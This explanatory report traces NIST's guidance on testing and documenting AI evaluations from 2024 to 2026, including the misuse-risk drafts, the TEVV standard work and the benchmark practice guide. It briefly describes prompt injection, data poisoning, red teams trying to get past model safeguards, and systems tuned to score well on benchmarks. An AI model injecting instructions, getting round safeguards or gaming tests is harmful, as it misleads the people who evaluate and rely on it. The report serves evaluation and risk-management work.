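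The same difference appears in the advice on red-teaming for security. In MS-2.7-007, NIST lists attacks to try, such as prompt injection (slipping instructions into the material a system reads) and data poisoning (tampering with its training data), but doesn't mention writing anything down. In the Playbook's entry for the same subcategory, NIST suggests documenting the results of red-team exercises and the range of conditions they covered. An evaluator needs both documents because the profile is more specific about what to test but less so about what to record.

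### Criticism and current status

*NIST AI 600-1*, an unsigned online guide named after the profile, describes the lack of coverage of AI agents as the profile's key gap. The criticism is fair, because NIST mentions autonomous agents only in MS-2.7-001, as one entry in a long list of security concerns. NIST also includes no action for evaluators to record an agent's scaffolding or sandbox, although both can change the agent's score.

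In the profile, NIST defends the document's limits. It describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, and says that it included only risks with evidence behind them and that future revisions may add risks and actions. This was a good defense in July 2024, but it has weakened because NIST has not published a revision since. For instance, the profile still reports that language models gave people minimal help beyond a search engine in planning biological attacks, a finding from studies of models that are now several generations old.

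President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile. In June 2026, NIST still presented the July 2024 version as current, on the same page that announced the revision of the main framework. The framework's title also still uses "AI" despite the change of terminology to "super intelligence". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on September 30, 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

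The revision could affect the profile more than the framework itself. If NIST also removed the topics that the White House wants out of the framework from the profile, it would have to reconsider at least three of the twelve risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. It might also have to drop its advice to recruit demographically diverse red teams. These changes would matter outside NIST because a Texas law refers to the profile by name.

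## July 2024 to January 2025: draft guidance on misuse of foundation models

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on a broad range of data, that people can adapt to many uses. The model behind the water company's chatbot may also be able to find security flaws in software or explain laboratory procedures. These abilities help engineers and biologists, but criminals could use them too. NIST published the first draft of its guidelines on this problem, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), on the same day as the generative AI profile.

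The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then the name of NIST's center for evaluating advanced AI, wrote the draft under Executive Order 14110. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training) that is very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. The order also required companies to report red-teaming results for such models to the Commerce Department, a duty that ended when President Trump revoked the order.

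AI 800-1 is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help attack a power grid, build weapons of mass destruction or create sexual images of children. It doesn't cover errors such as a chatbot inventing a late fee. NIST addressed the draft mainly to the company that first develops a model, because that company has the most influence over the model's abilities, safeguards and release.

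### Seven objectives and 21 practices

The first draft has seven objectives for developers. Before building a model, the developer anticipates how people might misuse it (objective 1) and decides how much risk is unacceptable (2). The developer protects the model from theft (3), since many safeguards stop working once an attacker has a copy. The developer also measures the risk (4), releases the model only if the risk is acceptable (5), watches for misuse afterwards (6), and tells the public and others how it managed the risk (7).

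NIST divided the objectives into 21 practices, each with recommendations and, in all but one case, a list of things to document. A developer can replace a practice with another, but NIST suggests documenting the substitute in similar detail and explaining why it works at least as well.

Under the draft guidance, a developer should adjust or halt development if the risk of model theft is too high, until it has fixed the problem. It should also decide whether to modify, delay or cancel a risky release. But each developer sets its own risk thresholds and may weigh the model's benefits against the risk, so two companies could follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

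### How to measure misuse risk

Measurement begins with a threat profile, which combines an ability of the model, a person or group who might exploit it, and the malicious task they might complete. In a made-up example, a criminal gang with little technical skill uses a model's ability to find software flaws to break into a water company's billing system. The developer estimates how much damage a successful attack would do, how often gangs might try, and how much the model would help them compared with the tools they already have.

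That comparison can lower the estimate considerably. The gang may already own hacking software that works better than the model, and for some weapons the equipment and materials are a bigger obstacle than the knowledge. In the first draft, NIST left the comparison to the developer's judgment and did not describe an experiment to check it.

The developer must then find out what the model can do. It can't let the model attack a real company, so it may use a proxy task, a safe exercise similar enough to the real crime to support a conclusion about it. In this example, the model could try to break into a mock billing system. The developer may also compare the new model with a proxy model, an older one whose misuse risks researchers already know. If the two score alike across a broad range of tests, the older model's results may be enough to judge the new one. If the comparison is inconclusive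 or suggests a significant risk, the developer should test the new model separately.

Cheap tests are useful mainly for ruling out danger. If a model can't find a simple flaw in ten lines of code, it probably can't break into a billing system, and the developer doesn't need to test further. A model that finds the flaw may or may not be dangerous, so NIST recommends a more precise and expensive test. This reasoning fails if the test is harder than the real attack, because a model could then fail the test and still help attackers.

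The gang might also get more out of the model than a hurried tester would, for example by connecting it to other software. NIST therefore recommends testing a reasonably well-optimized system and explicitly accounting for any remaining difference in effort. It also recommends keeping test questions out of the training data and measuring any overlap.

A capable model may still be hard to misuse if it refuses harmful requests or if its developer blocks suspicious users. Before a developer claims that such safeguards work, it should check that an adequately resourced red team can't get past them. NIST recommends using outside experts who are independent of the developer. If attackers would have six months but the red team has only two weeks, the developer can compensate by giving the team more access or an easier task. The developer should also state how long it expects the result to hold, since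 new ways around safeguards keep becoming public.

The first draft advises developers to assess how uncertain their forecasts are and to consider leaving a margin of safety below the highest risk they would accept, with a larger margin for severe or poorly understood risks. It does not mention confidence intervals or sample sizes. A confidence interval would address only part of the uncertainty, because it shows how precise a score is, not whether success in a mock billing system predicts success in a real one.

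### What developers would document and publish

| Practice in the first draft | What the developer documents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 List threat profiles | The list; how it chose the profiles and judged their coverage; the experts involved |
| 1.2 Assess their impact | An impact assessment for each profile |
| 1.3 Estimate the model's abilities before development | The estimates; later measurements; comparisons with common benchmarks |
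| 2.1 Decide what risk is unacceptable | The thresholds |
| 2.2 Plan how to manage risk | Safeguards it expects to have over time, and what it will do if they prove inadequate |
| 3.1 Assess the risk of theft | A summary of the evidence, including security tests |
| 3.2 Compare that risk with its tolerance | The risk assessments |
| 3.3 Maintain security | A summary of security measures |
| 4.1 Measure dangerous abilities | Test tasks for each profile and a sample of the data; methods; how the tasks relate to the dangerous ability; any proxy model and the evidence that it is comparable |
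| 4.2 Test safeguards with red teams | The team's goal, composition, expertise, resources and timelines; results at different levels of access; strategies tried |
| 5.1 Assess each planned release | The level of access, the risks and the planned safeguards |
| 5.2 Add safeguards | A list of them and a summary of test results |
| 5.3 Release only if the risk is under control | The basis for the decision |
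| 6.1 Monitor for misuse | Its monitoring methods and how it checks that they work |
| 6.2 Respond to incidents | The process and who is responsible |
| 6.3 Protect staff who report problems | Its policies |
| 6.4 Protect outside researchers | Its promise not to sue them; how vetted researchers can get access |
| 6.5 Pay rewards for finding flaws | The terms and how to submit a flaw |
| 7.1 Publish transparency reports | No separate list |
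| 7.2 Disclose risk management practices | Who receives the information, and what kinds |
| 7.3 Report incidents | The reporting process, with an example |

NIST describes these records as information that a developer "could" share with the public or with selected parties, but Practice 7.2 recommends regular disclosure in at least as much detail as the lists contain. The recipients should be independent of the people who develop and release the model, and free to hold the company to account, for instance by making deficiencies public.

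Under Practice 7.1, the public report should give the methods and results of pre-release tests in as much detail as public safety allows. It should also describe the safeguards, relevant facts about the training data, the company's internal decision process, and steps other businesses should take when they build on the model. The developer should update the report regularly, for example with each major version. Under Practice 7.3, the developer should also send verified reports of misuse to outside parties such as AI incident databases.

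The most demanding entry on test records is under Practice 4.1, where NIST suggests describing each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it". The table below marks a checklist item as "implied" if only this phrase covers it.

| Checklist item | First draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, version, date | Implied |
| 2. Test items | Explicit: tasks and a representative sample of the data |
| 3. Prompts, tools, settings | Implied |
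| 4. Scoring rule and grader | Implied |
| 5. Runs and exclusions | Implied |
| 6. Score and uncertainty | Partial: results only |
| 7. Tester and access | Partial: red teams only |
| 8. Limits | Explicit: how the test tasks relate to the dangerous ability |
| **Result** | **2 explicit, 2 partial, 4 implied** |

This is stronger than anything in the generative AI profile, whose actions don't include writing a reproducible description. A developer that took the phrase literally would have to record nearly everything on the checklist. But the developer decides what a second tester would need, and an engineer who forgot to record the temperature might sincerely believe the description was complete. Outsiders who lack the test data can't easily check the description by repeating the test.

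### Changes to the records in the second draft

NIST released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on January 15, 2025, days before the change of administration. It has nearly 60 pages before its endnotes, compared with about 20 in the first draft. Most of the added length comes from three appendices, on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. The second draft keeps the seven objectives, with new wording, and contains 20 practices.

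NIST's guidance on recording tests became more specific. The list under Practice 4.1 now includes results, and NIST gives examples of the detail needed to reproduce an evaluation: data collection, prompts, "inference parameters" (settings such as temperature) and "evaluator models" (presumably AI graders). In the chemical and biological appendix, NIST suggests that developers share the number of runs, the tools available to the model, and the expert assessors' backgrounds and scoring rubric. For uplift studies, it also suggests sharing sample-size calculations and the criteria for selecting participants.

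Following all these suggestions in a chemical or biological test would explicitly cover three checklist items (2, 3 and 8) and partly cover four (4 to 7). The suggestions only imply the tested model's version and the test date, and they don't cover exclusions. The cyber appendix is less specific. It recommends documenting "key methodological decisions", without listing them, and reporting experiments that show how much each technique contributed to improving the model's performance.

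Other records became vaguer or disappeared. Under the first draft, developers would document the thresholds above which they considered risk unacceptable. The second draft replaces these with the developers' criteria for matching safeguards to a model's abilities and their argument that the safeguards are adequate. This may be more practical, because abilities are easier to measure than risk. But an outsider could have compared a risk estimate with a documented threshold, and has no similar standard for judging the developer's argument.

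The second draft also no longer asks for a summary of the strategies a red team tried, and it asks for a "high-level summary" of the team's results. The first draft recommended that red teams be independent, but the second lists independence as one of several factors in choosing them. Practice 7.2 no longer mentions recipients who can hold the developer to account. It instead recommends that developers share information with other companies in the supply chain "to advance the science of AI safety". A new entry recommends recording weaknesses in evaluations, safeguards and risk management, as well as errors in the company's disclosures, but labels this record "for internal use".

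The second draft also softened the advice on stopping a model's release or development. It removed the option to cancel a release, leaving modification or delay. It also replaced the first draft's statement that it might be appropriate not to develop a dangerous model at all with one that goes no further than delaying development.

### Marginal risk, open models and other companies

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. The first draft told developers to compare a model with an attacker's other resources, but did not use the term. NIST made marginal risk part of the second draft's scope, so the guidance now applies only to the "additional or novel" risk from a model.

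The cyber appendix gives an example in which attackers spend 20% of their time on a task that a model can automate. With the model, each attack takes 80% as long, so they can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If *B* is the current harm from such attacks, the new harm is 1.25*B* and the marginal risk is 0.25*B*. If the current harm is $40 million a year, the model would add $10 million. NIST warns that the true effect could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to attack, or larger, because quicker attacks may attract more criminals.

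A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, which includes models that are already available. If five companies in turn release slightly better models, each can find that its own adds little risk, even if the five together add a lot. The documentation list calls for a risk assessment but does not specifically mention the baseline. A developer could therefore report a low marginal risk without saying what it compared the model with.

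The change matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the learned parameters) anyone can download. Their developers can't withdraw a model after release or see how people use it. In the first draft, NIST listed control over access to the weights as a separate safeguard, but said developers should weigh it against the benefits of openness for research and innovation. It also warned that sharing weights could severely limit monitoring and responses to misuse.

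NIST replaced that safeguard in the second draft with "release the model in stages", which includes offering a model through an online service before releasing its weights. It kept the warning that a release is hard to reverse. The objective on theft became one on unauthorized access, with "if necessary" in its title, so a developer that plans to publish a low-risk model has no reason to guard it from theft. NIST also added advice for open models, such as collecting reports of misuse and working with the websites that host the models.

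The first draft mentioned companies other than the initial developer but gave them no separate guidance. The second draft has a section on eight groups, including cloud providers, hosting platforms, app stores, businesses that adapt models, outside evaluators, and the public. The water company would count as a deployer and could use the developer's information as a starting point for managing the risks of its own chatbot. NIST directs outside evaluators to the documentation lists, so the lists can also serve as a guide to what an auditor might request.

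### Comments on the drafts

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Several changes match their requests, though NIST did not publish a reply to each comment with the new draft.

In *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. SIIA also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. In the second draft, NIST added a footnote conceding that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science. It also told developers to act in proportion to the risks of their own models. But it removed the word "aspirational", which the first draft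 had used to define an objective.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The new material on open models and marginal risk is consistent with this claim, and NIST says the changes support both open and closed development.

Groups concerned with risk asked for more detail. EPIC (2024) called for "actionable" ways to reduce risk, and NIST said it added the appendix on measurement to make the guidelines more actionable. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) requested a way to report incidents after release. The first draft already covered sending reports to databases, but its advice on raising concerns inside a company applied only to employees and contractors. NIST extended that advice to the public. The center also asked for guidance on misuse that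 spreads through networks of AI agents, but the second draft does not provide any.

In its comments on the first draft, the policy institute IAPS proposed reorganizing the objectives to follow a model's lifecycle from training to incident analysis. NIST kept its structure but added a diagram that links each objective to lifecycle stages. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a safety group, praised the additional detail on timing and the supply chain.

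The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, welcomed what it saw as a more explicit statement of the guidelines' limits, and pointed out that they don't help developers prevent bias or discrimination. The second draft is more explicit in one respect, because its glossary restricts the definition of a foundation model to "these guidelines only". But it no longer expressly names bias, discrimination and hallucination as outside its scope, as the first draft did.

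### Status since March 2025

NIST kept the comment period for the second draft open until March 15, 2025, even after President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidelines. A NIST publication list dated March 2, 2026 still has both versions under "current drafts", and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by December 2026.

ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to draw on the unfinished draft for a series of "overlays", which adapt its catalog of security controls to AI systems. Meanwhile, the renamed center published other documents in the AI 800 series and tested individual models, including the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST. A contract that refers to AI 800-1 should specify which draft, because only a supplier following the first draft would have to document its risk thresholds.

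## 2025 to 2026: a new mandate and a general standard for AI testing

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 and issued Executive Order 14179 soon afterward. The Cloud Security Alliance's *NIST AI Consortium* (2026), a briefing for companies that manage AI risk, describes a shift in emphasis from testing the most advanced models for safety before release to supporting innovation alongside risk management.

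When the U.S. AI Safety Institute became CAISI, it dropped "safety" from its name but kept testing models for dangerous abilities. A March overview by NIST (2026) lists evaluations of models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, which CAISI coordinates with other agencies. It also lists automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, tests of how well models resist new attacks, and "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models. One finding was that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek promote the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. In January 2026 NIST asked the public about the security of AI agents, partly to help CAISI develop evaluation methods and guidelines.

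The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST two tasks that affect its testing guidance. The first was to remove certain topics from the AI RMF, which led to the revision now in progress. The second was to support the "collaborative establishment of a new measurement science", as quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance. The goal is to identify techniques and metrics for AI that are proven, scalable and compatible with one another. At present, two chatbot sellers can both report "accuracy" and mean different things by it, but an agreed metric would let the water company compare their products directly.

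### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST assigned much of this work to a group of outside organizations that it had founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. More than 280 organizations had joined by the time NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium on May 29, 2026. NIST also widened the group's scope to include innovation and AI adoption, and invited new members.

FedScoop, a federal technology news site, saw the new wording as "continuing the trend away from safety". The Cloud Security Alliance describes a sharper break, saying that NIST's main role under the old consortium was to evaluate advanced models for catastrophic risk. NIST says that the consortium existed to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI, and that this work will continue. NIST is also restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

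That group is one of six. Another, run with IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, looks for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning in language models. NIST is still studying misinformation, although the White House told it to remove the term from the AI RMF. The other four groups work on gaps in evaluation science, tools for NIST's ARIA program, a TEVV standard and documentation.

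The last two task groups could affect what evaluators record. The AI TEVV Zero Draft Task Group will help organizations determine whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. The AI Documentation Cards Task Group will produce templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and TEVV. A TEVV template could give evaluators the fixed list of fields that the AI RMF lacks. NIST's July 2026 templates for public documentation cover only models and datasets.

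Outsiders may find it hard to follow the groups' work. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may share NIST's announcements, but they may publicly describe their role only with a short statement written by NIST, and they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST gives members the complete list of the consortium's activities. Only organizations, including foreign ones, can join, and each must sign a research agreement and contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026. By October, it was inviting organizations to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence", though the consortium still had "AI" in its name.

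### From a NIST draft to an international standard

NIST announced its zero-draft project in March 2025 in response to two complaints about AI standards. Standards bodies were too slow for such a fast-moving technology, and too few kinds of experts took part. It is difficult to fix both problems at once, because a larger and more varied group usually needs longer to agree. NIST tries to do so by collecting opinions before the formal process starts and then giving the standards body an advanced draft. For the TEVV standard, the route has six steps:

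1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones to pursue. It offered four and chose two, TEVV and the documentation of models and datasets.
2. NIST publishes an outline and collects comments. For TEVV, it promised to consider comments received by September 12, 2025, when writing its first full draft.
3. NIST writes the full draft and revises it after further rounds of comments.
4. NIST publishes the final version and submits it to INCITS/AI, the US committee.
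5. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the text as a new project to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.
6. If SC 42 accepts the project, its members revise the text until they reach consensus.

NIST loses control of the text at step 4. Until then it can reject any comment, because the zero draft is NIST's own proposal. From step 5, NIST can contribute only as an ordinary participant, and it does not expect to maintain the document. NIST warns that its zero drafts will probably change during formal standardization. If a company copies wording from a zero draft into a contract, the international standard may end up requiring something different.

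Either body could also decline the proposal. NIST (2025) plans to publish its final draft as well as submit it, so the text would still be available, but it would have no more authority than NIST's other voluntary guidance.

*AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a 2026 slide deck by Jesse Dunietz, places the project between steps 2 and 3. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, says that staff are turning the outlines and comments into "concrete text". They are also getting advice from the consortium and from listening sessions that other organizations host. The Cloud Security Alliance estimated in June 2026 that formal standardization could begin within one to two years.

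### The outline of July 2025

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes a standard with five clauses and two appendices. The first three clauses would set the scope, refer to other standards and define terms. Clause 4 would explain the concepts and limits of TEVV, and Clause 5 would cover how an organization prepares for it. The appendices would contain worked examples and a catalog of methods.

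In NIST's concept map, evaluation is the broadest of the four TEVV terms and can combine several methods, such as interviewing users to learn what they need and then running a benchmark based on those needs. NIST wants the terms to match their use in fields such as medicine, manufacturing and nuclear energy, because reports and audits in those fields increasingly include results about AI.

The stage of a system's life, such as design, training or deployment, is one of several factors that would shape an evaluation under the standard, along with the system's use, the legal environment and the evaluator's place in the supply chain. NIST did not organize the standard by stage, but the catalog may note the stages at which each method works best.

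Under the standard, an organization first decides what it needs to know, then turns that into characteristics it can assess, and then chooses methods that its budget and technology allow. Mistakes early in this sequence can make a careful test useless. NIST's example is an organization that wants to know whether its system is secure but tests only the model. If the water company did this, it might show that its chatbot resists malicious prompts but miss that anyone can access the customer database behind it.

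Some objectives are hard to turn into numbers. To find out whether customers are satisfied with the chatbot, the company could count how many phone the billing office afterwards. The count is easy to repeat but misses customers who gave up without calling. A survey would catch some of those customers, but it would cost more and be less precise. NIST describes this as a tension between reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) and validity (whether they measure the right thing). It adds that TEVV may never fully settle some questions, especially disputed ones about ethical behavior.

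Testing large models has further limits. Evaluators generally can't use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Test results can also go out of date when a system's operating conditions change.

### What the outline would have evaluators record

NIST says the methodology section of an AI evaluation should be longer than in other fields and should discuss the evaluators' choices more fully. Readers need to know what the evaluators could and could not measure, how accurate, general and uncertain the results are, which circumstances affected them, and why the evaluators prioritized some objectives over others. The documentation should also show that the evaluators followed appropriate procedures and defined their measures properly.

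| Checklist item | Documentation described in the outline |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, version, date | Implied: how the results may become outdated, which readers can't judge without a version and a date |
| 2. Test items | Partial: how the evaluators defined their data points |
| 3. Prompts, tools, settings | Partial: relevant "environmental or contextual factors" |
| 4. Scoring rule and grader | Partial: how they defined their measures, but not who or what did the grading |
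| 5. Runs and exclusions | Missing |
| 6. Score and uncertainty | Explicit: how accurate and uncertain the results are |
| 7. Tester and access | Missing |
| 8. Limits | Explicit: what they could not measure and how far the results generalize |
| **Result** | **2 explicit, 3 partial, 1 implied, 2 missing** |

The TEVV outline is strongest on the reasons for a test's design, which the checklist doesn't cover. In the misuse guidelines, NIST suggested including enough detail for someone else to reproduce a test, but a report that followed only the outline might not include that much. Clause 5 would cover the independence of assessors, but NIST doesn't list their identity among the things to document. The full draft could add these details, since NIST presents its list as incomplete.

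NIST decided not to prescribe methods on the grounds, as in 2023, that the field is changing too quickly. It therefore put its catalog of methods in an appendix, which it calls "necessarily incomplete". But NIST also acknowledges that some areas are relatively mature, and that well-established methods exist for supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples. The rate of change is a weak reason to leave those methods out of the main text, though a standard for every kind of AI would become very long if it included them all.

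### Four responses to the outline

TechNet and Hugging Face praised NIST for not prescribing methods, but they also asked for much more detail, as did the Frontier Model Forum and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The four disagreed mainly about which parts of the standard should be specific.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit that AI companies support, wanted a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. It contrasted such systems with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, for which evaluators can specify tests in advance because they know its inputs, its outputs and roughly what can go wrong. Evaluators can't list everything a general-purpose model might do, and some of its abilities in biology or cybersecurity could cause sudden, irreversible harm. The forum therefore recommended detailed threat modeling, help from specialists with laboratory experience, and comparisons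 of a model's risk with that of existing tools.

The forum suggested drawing this guidance from its own technical reports, which rely on its member companies' expertise. Those companies have more experience testing advanced models than almost anyone else, but they would also be helping to write the standard for judging their own products. Other experts can object through the international process.

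The forum also pointed out two gaps in the outline. NIST did not define "model" and "system", although developers usually add safeguards to a model before release and the finished system may behave differently. NIST also did not make clear whether the standard would cover conformity assessment or only the tests that companies run while building and deploying a system. The second gap matters for record-keeping because an outside assessor needs evidence that colleagues on the same project might not write down.

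The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, sent eight short recommendations. It wanted the standard to treat adversarial evaluation, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system fail, as a foundation instead of an appendix entry. It also asked for guidance on "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders in a security exercise work together to fix the problems they find. Its other requests included a standard way to rate the severity of problems, monitoring after release, and checks on where a model came from.

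TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, covered all eight of the Chamber's points at greater length and added two more, on automated testing and on metrics. It thanked NIST for not "mandating prescriptive TEVV methods" but wanted red-teaming to be a "core, rather than optional, step for high-risk systems", which would prescribe a method for at least some systems. It also proposed a library of mathematically defined metrics, because calling a model "robust" or "fair" is not enough without a common way to measure those qualities. This proposal is consistent with its support for non-prescriptive guidance because organizations could choose which metrics to use.

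Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than two million public AI models, focused less on security. It wanted Clause 4 to include the principles that psychologists and other social scientists use to check their measurements. An evaluator could, for example, turn multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones. If the model's score falls sharply, the model may have learned the format or memorized the answers. Hugging Face also wanted criteria for retiring benchmarks on which most models now score near the maximum, and guidance on accepted thresholds for validity and reliability. Such thresholds would be more prescriptive than anything in the outline.

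These priorities could lead to different tests of the same chatbot. Following TechNet's advice, the water company would hire people to attack the chatbot, while following Hugging Face's, it would first check whether its 300 test questions measure what customers need. The forum would have little to add unless the underlying model had dangerous abilities, and the company would probably rely on the model's developer to test for those. A company could combine all three approaches, but one with a small budget would have to choose, and NIST would influence that choice through what it put in the main text.

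Hugging Face was the only one of the four to recommend a format for test records. It asked NIST to build on Model Cards and Dataset Cards, which developers already use, instead of a parallel system. Evaluators would publish their results, with confidence intervals and a clear account of the uncertainty, in one version for people and another for software. The machine-readable version would let a buyer collect results from many suppliers automatically. Hugging Face offered its own platform for trials of the standard, so the proposal would also suit the company.

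TechNet wanted a different kind of documentation, a "chain of custody" that would record a model's origin, training data, architecture and components so that a buyer could trace a problem to its source. The Chamber made a similar request in one paragraph, and the forum made no recommendation on documentation. A buyer could use both kinds of record, since a model with a perfect chain of custody may still have been poorly tested. None of the four letters asked NIST to require test dates or a list of exclusions.

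### TEVV-Athlon: designing an assessment

On August 7, 2026, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), a second general text on TEVV. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organizations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". The framework covers statistical models, language models, agents and other kinds of AI.

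An organization that follows the framework produces a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment made up of what NIST calls Events, Tools and Blocks. Roughly, an Event is a test activity, a Tool is an instrument for collecting or scoring data, and a Block is one of the things the organization wants to measure. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*, a university notice, describes Blocks as "targeted measurement domains". Evaluators test the system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks.

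The work has four stages, which *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". NIST illustrates them in the draft with an example assessment. The water company's chatbot is another example, with invented numbers.

In the first stage, the company states its objective, which is to answer billing questions without misleading customers or revealing their data. In the second, it divides the objective into three Blocks and chooses an Event and a Tool for each. It carries out the tests in the third stage and gets these results:

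| Block | Event | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The chatbot answers 300 billing questions | Answer key | 285 correct (95%) |
| Customer understanding | 400 customers use it with a sample bill | Quiz on the amount due | 340 correct (85%) |
| Privacy | Five testers spend two days trying to obtain a stranger's data | Chat logs | One address revealed |

The fourth stage is to interpret the results together. The company reads the chats of the 60 customers who failed the quiz and finds that 15 got a wrong answer, while 45 misread a correct one. The answers therefore need to be clearer as well as more accurate. The company changes their format, fixes the flaw that revealed the address and repeats the tests before release.

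If the company had run only the first test, it might have released the chatbot because of its 95% score. According to Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, NIST warns against this mistake in the draft by citing Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer can tune a system to do well on a benchmark without improving its performance in real use. NIST therefore recommends several complementary methods, including tests in realistic conditions. It had already combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in its ARIA pilot, as it reported in November 2025.

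### The record that a TEVV-Athlon produces

The framework produces data on each Block and an interpretation of that data. The scores below apply to the four stages as NIST and Marks describe them. The draft also includes practical guidance on how to conduct an assessment, so an organization that follows all of it may record more than the scores reflect.

| Checklist item | Record from the four stages |
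|---|---|
| 1. Model, version, date | Not specified |
| 2. Test items | Partial: the Events |
| 3. Prompts, tools, settings | Not specified (a Tool belongs to the evaluator, not the model) |
| 4. Scoring rule and grader | Partial: the Tools |
| 5. Runs and exclusions | Not specified |
| 6. Score and uncertainty | Partial: data on each Block |
| 7. Tester and access | Not specified |
| 8. Limits | Partial: an interpretation of the results in light of the objective |
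| **Result** | **0 explicit, 4 partial, 4 not specified** |

If the water company filed only its table of results, someone reading it a year later would learn what the company tested and how well the chatbot did, but not which version of the chatbot it was or how many times the company asked each question.

Marks considers the framework's flexibility part of its value and warns compliance departments not to remove it through standardization. In his experience, organizations can become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. For any result, he would ask what the organization was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected them, and what it didn't test. The answers would improve item 8 considerably and match much of what NIST requested in the TEVV outline.

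The warning applies less well to the other items. Requiring every organization to reach the same score on the same benchmark would give developers a target, but requiring every report to state the model's version and the number of runs would not. A required form can still encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking, but a buyer who compares two suppliers needs the same basic facts from both. Marks himself notes that companies often depend on evaluation reports from their vendors.

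### How TEVV-Athlon relates to the zero draft

TEVV-Athlon is separate from the TEVV zero draft and does not replace it. NIST presents the framework as a response to the AI RMF's call for TEVV, and its announcement doesn't mention the zero draft or any plan to send AI 200-2 to a standards body. NIST set up the consortium's task group on the zero draft less than three months before it released TEVV-Athlon. It collects comments on the two texts at separate addresses.

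The zero draft and TEVV-Athlon both start from an organization's objectives and leave the choice of methods open. The zero draft is meant to supply general vocabulary and principles, while TEVV-Athlon offers a particular procedure. Reviewers of AI 200-2 had until October 6, 2026, to comment, and NIST may use their comments on the definitions of the four TEVV terms when it writes the zero draft. If SC 42 later changes those definitions, NIST will have to revise its own framework or let the two texts use the same terms differently.

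## 2026: practice guides for benchmark tests and uplift studies

The AI RMF, the TEVV outline and TEVV-Athlon apply to almost any AI system, so NIST left the choice of methods to the evaluator. In 2026 its center for advanced AI wrote one guide to automated benchmarks, which software runs and scores without a human grader, and another to uplift studies.

NIST released an initial public draft of its benchmark guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), on January 30, 2026. NIST based the draft partly on the center's work with US AI organizations. It wrote the guide mainly for technical staff at outside evaluators and at companies that develop or use AI, and secondarily for managers and procurement staff who read test reports. NIST says automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose, but thinks they may be particularly useful to organizations short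 of time, expertise or money.

The draft has three parts, which contain nine numbered practices.

| Practice | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | Defines the objectives of the evaluation |
| 1.2 | Selects benchmarks that meet those objectives |
| 2.1 | Designs the protocol, meaning the procedures and settings for the whole test |
| 2.2 | Writes the evaluation code |
| 2.3 | Runs the evaluation and tracks the results |
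| 2.4 | Debugs the evaluation |
| 3.1 | Analyzes the results statistically and quantifies their uncertainty |
| 3.2 | Shares details of the evaluation and its data |
| 3.3 | Reports qualified claims |

NIST calls these practices preliminary and labels some of its recommendations "emerging". It asked reviewers which practices are established and which are emerging. The difference could matter in a contract, because a supplier may reasonably object to a required practice that few evaluators have tried.

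### Objectives and choice of benchmark

Practice 1.1 comes first because the objective determines which result matters. The water company may want to know how often its chatbot gives the right amount due, which is a question about average behavior, while its security officer may want to know the worst thing the chatbot could reveal. NIST notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A benchmark that measures average behavior well may contain none of the rare cases that worry the security officer.

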